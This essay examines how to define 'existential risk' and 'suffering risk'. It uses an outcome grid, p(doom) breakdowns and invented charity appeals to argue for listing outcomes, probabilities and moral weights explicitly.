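As a replacement, Arepo suggested sorting losses of expected value into "contractions", which reduce expected population, and decreases in average wellbeing. A commenter gave an example of a loss that is neither. Suppose the future will certainly have a population of 3 (in some very large unit) with a wellbeing of 3 each, for a total of 9. An event then makes the population equally likely to be 7 with a wellbeing of 1 each, or 1 with a wellbeing of 7 each. The expected total falls from 9 to 7, although expected population and expected average wellbeing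 both rise from 3 to 4. Arepo conceded the point and kept the two terms only as rules of thumb.

Another commenter raised a problem that matters more for hellish futures. If average wellbeing is −1, reducing the population from 7 to 1 raises the total from −7 to −1. This still counts as "regress", so the vocabulary isn't neutral about whether the future is good.

A participant in the discussion *How would you define "existential risk?"* (Linch, 2021) also recommended giving up categories and talking only about expected value. That would end the arguments about thresholds. But a reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper objected that defining catastrophe by lost value makes the definition depend entirely on the word "value", which is opaque. A donor who hears that a project adds 2 units of expected value can't tell whether it prevents deaths or torture, or whose weighting of the two produced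 the figure.

Another participant in Linch's discussion proposed keeping the category but lowering the standard for how good the future must still be able to get. On this proposal, no existential catastrophe has happened if the future can still be astronomically good, which might mean at least 10²¹ times as good as one year in the lives of the billion happiest people of 2020. Wonderful futures that fall short of the best sensibly don't count as catastrophes. But the proposal still groups an empty universe with a universe of agony, since neither meets the standard.

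### Separate headings and graded scales

Althaus and Gloor propose treating suffering risks as a separate class, which makes hellish futures hard to overlook. The Sentience Institute draws a related distinction between risks to the number of individuals in the long-term future ("population risks") and risks to how well their lives go ("quality risks"). Separate categories suit organisations with separate programmes, but they can lead to double counting, and the suffering-risk category needs a stated threshold to exclude very good futures that contain minor suffering.

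The three levels in *Levels of Doom* (eutopia, disempowerment and extinction) distinguish a comfortable life under machines from death well. Eutopia requires that people who want to become more than biologically human have the resources and freedom to do so, with no fixed limit. All three levels describe what happens to humans, and vast suffering can occur at any of them. A grid that records suffering separately therefore works better than adding a fourth level for hellish futures, which would presumably sit below extinction.

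| What happens to humans | Little suffering | Vast suffering |
|---|---|---|
| They stay in control | A flourishing civilisation | A prosperous civilisation that mistreats animals or software on millions of planets |
| They survive without control | People live like protected pandas | An AI torments the survivors |
| They die out | An empty universe | An AI fills space with suffering minds |

The narrow sense of "existential risk" covers the lower two rows and "suffering risk" covers the right-hand column, so they share two cells. But the grid doesn't show happiness, so the prosperous civilisation might be a good future or a terrible one, depending on how many of its inhabitants suffer and how one weighs their suffering.

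### A working procedure

Because every name obscures something, the safest practice is to describe the outcomes themselves and use the names as headings. Someone arguing for either kind of work can do this in five steps.

1. State the sense in which you use "existential risk" or "suffering risk", including any threshold.
2. List the outcomes it covers, without overlaps, and give the period you have in mind.
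3. Give a probability or a range for each outcome, or say that you have no estimate.
4. Say what the proposed action does to each outcome, including any that it makes more likely.
5. Name the moral weights on which the conclusion depends, and say where it would change.

People who exchange estimates of "p(doom)" often skip the first two steps. King (2024) complains in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the phrase can mean, among other things, the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that we die soon after someone builds a sufficiently powerful system. *taboo p doom* adds that two people can give the same estimate when one imagines machines taking humans apart for their atoms and the other imagines a slow loss of control in which nobody dies. Preventing these two outcomes would probably require different interventions.

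An estimate can be broken down in a line or two. One AI safety researcher put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, made up of 22% for an AI takeover, 9% for additional extinction risk from other causes and 15% for everything else. Because these don't overlap, a reader can add them up or use only the ones that matter to her. The breakdown still doesn't give the chance of a hellish future, because the 15% combines permanent dystopia with things like unwise commitments.

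*against if anyone builds it everyone dies* is similarly careful, giving a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone and perhaps an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. These estimates separate the causes but group extinction with disempowerment.

People are most likely to leave out the step about moral weights. Cremer and Kemp say one advantage of Bostrom's openly transhumanist definition is that readers can recognise its values and reject them. An abstract definition can bring in the same values unnoticed. However, stating a general outlook is less useful than stating the point at which the conclusion changes. In the earlier example, the refuge did harm only if a hellish future was more than 40 times as bad as a good one was good. A donor can compare that number with her own view without learning the names of any moral theories.

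### The substitution test

Alexander's advice to ban a disputed word suggests a quicker check for a finished text. The writer can replace the label with the full list of outcomes wherever it appears, which exposes any change of meaning. They can then cross out every outcome that the project doesn't affect and see whether the argument still gives its audience a reason to support the project. This shows whether the argument has moved from a claim about the whole class to a claim about one of its members.

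Here is an invented appeal for existential-risk work:

> Existential risks range from human extinction to worlds of endless suffering. There is a 10% chance of such a catastrophe this century. Whatever your moral views, you have every reason to help prevent it. Your gift will pay for laboratories that spot new pandemics early.

Suppose the 10% is made up of a 6% chance that humanity dies out, a 3% chance that it survives but permanently loses control, and a 1% chance that it survives into a hellish future. Pandemics account for 1 point of the 6, and the laboratories would reduce that to 0.8. After we cross out what the laboratories don't prevent, only extinction by pandemic is left. "Whatever your moral views" is then no longer true, and the 10% turns out to be 50 times the reduction on offer. An honest version might be:

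> We think there is a 1% chance that a pandemic will end humanity this century. Your gift will pay for laboratories that spot new diseases early, which we estimate would cut that chance to 0.8%. They won't make tyranny or cruelty any less likely. If humanity survives, we expect its future to be good, though there is about a 1% chance that it will be hellish. If you think that risk outweighs the good, this project may not be for you.

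A longer document could give the break-even point, calculated the same way as for the refuge. Leaving aside the futures without control, the laboratories do harm only if a hellish future is more than 90 times as bad as a good future is good.

An appeal for suffering-risk work can fail the same test:

> There is a 30% chance that the future will contain astronomical suffering. Imagine trillions of minds in torment, with no escape. Nothing could be worse, so nothing matters more than preventing it. Your gift will fund research into which software can suffer.

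Suppose that 29 of the 30 points are for a mostly happy future in which one mind in a thousand suffers terribly, and 1 point is for a future in which nearly all of them do. In a large enough population, both futures contain trillions of minds in torment, so the image is accurate. But "nothing could be worse" is true at most of the second, and the research mainly affects the first. The rewritten appeal would say:

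> We think there is a 29% chance of a mostly happy future in which one mind in a thousand suffers terribly, and a 1% chance of one in which nearly all do. Your gift will fund research into which software can suffer. We estimate that it would cut the 29% to 28% by sparing that minority. Our aim is to improve a mostly happy future, not to make one less likely. We don't know whether the research would affect the 1%. If you care only about reducing suffering, work on reducing the 1% chance may do more.

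The last sentence follows from the numbers. If the two populations are the same size and the victims suffer equally, cutting the 29% by one point removes 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 of a full hell in expectation. Cutting the 1% by a tenth of a point removes 0.001, a hundred times as much. The original appeal used the worst future to raise money for work on a much milder one.

Neither rewrite shows that the project is bad. Early detection of pandemics may be excellent value for nearly everyone alive now, and research on software that can suffer may be worthwhile on a symmetric view just because so few people do it. But each charity would have to argue for its own claim.

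### Persuasion and cooperation

Both rewritten appeals are about twice as long as the originals, and campaigners may reply that longer messages persuade fewer people. That is plausible, but only an experiment with both versions would show how much the extra words reduce support. A short message can pass the test if it names only what the project changes. "Help stop a pandemic that could end humanity" is accurate and shorter than any of the appeals above. The original needed more words because it was meant to interest people whom the project doesn't serve.

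Plain language can also be misunderstood. In the discussion under *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a participant recalled that when Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate that AI might kill everyone, people thought he meant job losses.

Campaigners may also worry that hellish scenarios repel audiences. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* argues that the opposite is true of political and business leaders. According to the essay, they have grown used to warnings of extinction and treat a weapon that could kill everyone as something to acquire before their rivals do. The thought of their own children in endless pain might stop them, as the fear of hell once moved medieval nobles to pay for cathedrals. A commenter replied that suffering risks are more speculative than extinction, and that talk of hell makes it easier to dismiss the subject as religion in scientific language. Both sides offer only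 historical analogies and personal impressions, so it isn't clear which message works better.

The essay also accepts that suffering risk is lower than extinction risk, but recommends emphasising suffering risk because doing so may be more effective. This is close to what antimonyanthony complained about, except that the essay is open about it. It also proposes some measures aimed directly at suffering, such as a ban on building AI systems that can cause sustained human suffering. Campaigners could describe the hellish scenarios in an appeal for that ban and pass the test, but if they were appealing for a general slowdown in AI development, they would have to explain why slower development makes those scenarios less likely.

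If hellish scenarios do repel people, an organisation can leave them out of its publicity, as long as it also leaves them out of the probabilities and reasons it gives. The test rules out including them only in the total.

The best argument for keeping one broad label is that it helps people with different values cooperate. Groups working to prevent extinction and groups working to prevent suffering can attend the same conferences, share research on AI and approach governments together. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* similarly argues that the demand for "no hellish outcomes" could unite AI safety researchers, animal welfare groups and human rights organisations. If every document began by listing moral disagreements, some of these alliances might never form.

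A dispute under Arepo's post shows who this may harm. A commenter, Fai, objected that longtermists talk about "humanity" and "future people" when they mean all sentient beings. Pablo answered that Ord explicitly includes the value of animals and of humanity's successors, and focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that can respond to moral arguments. Fai thought the wording was probably a sound way to avoid arguing two philosophical points at once, but worried that readers would forget the caveat. Fai also claimed that longtermist funders had not yet supported any animal welfare project for longtermist reasons. Pablo conceded that the terms could bias people's thinking.

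Groups with different values can support a joint programme without hiding such differences if each expects to gain from it. The list of outcomes shows what each would gain. They can still call the programme existential-risk work. If it later drops the research that one group joined for, that group can see this from the list and either ask for the research to be restored or leave.
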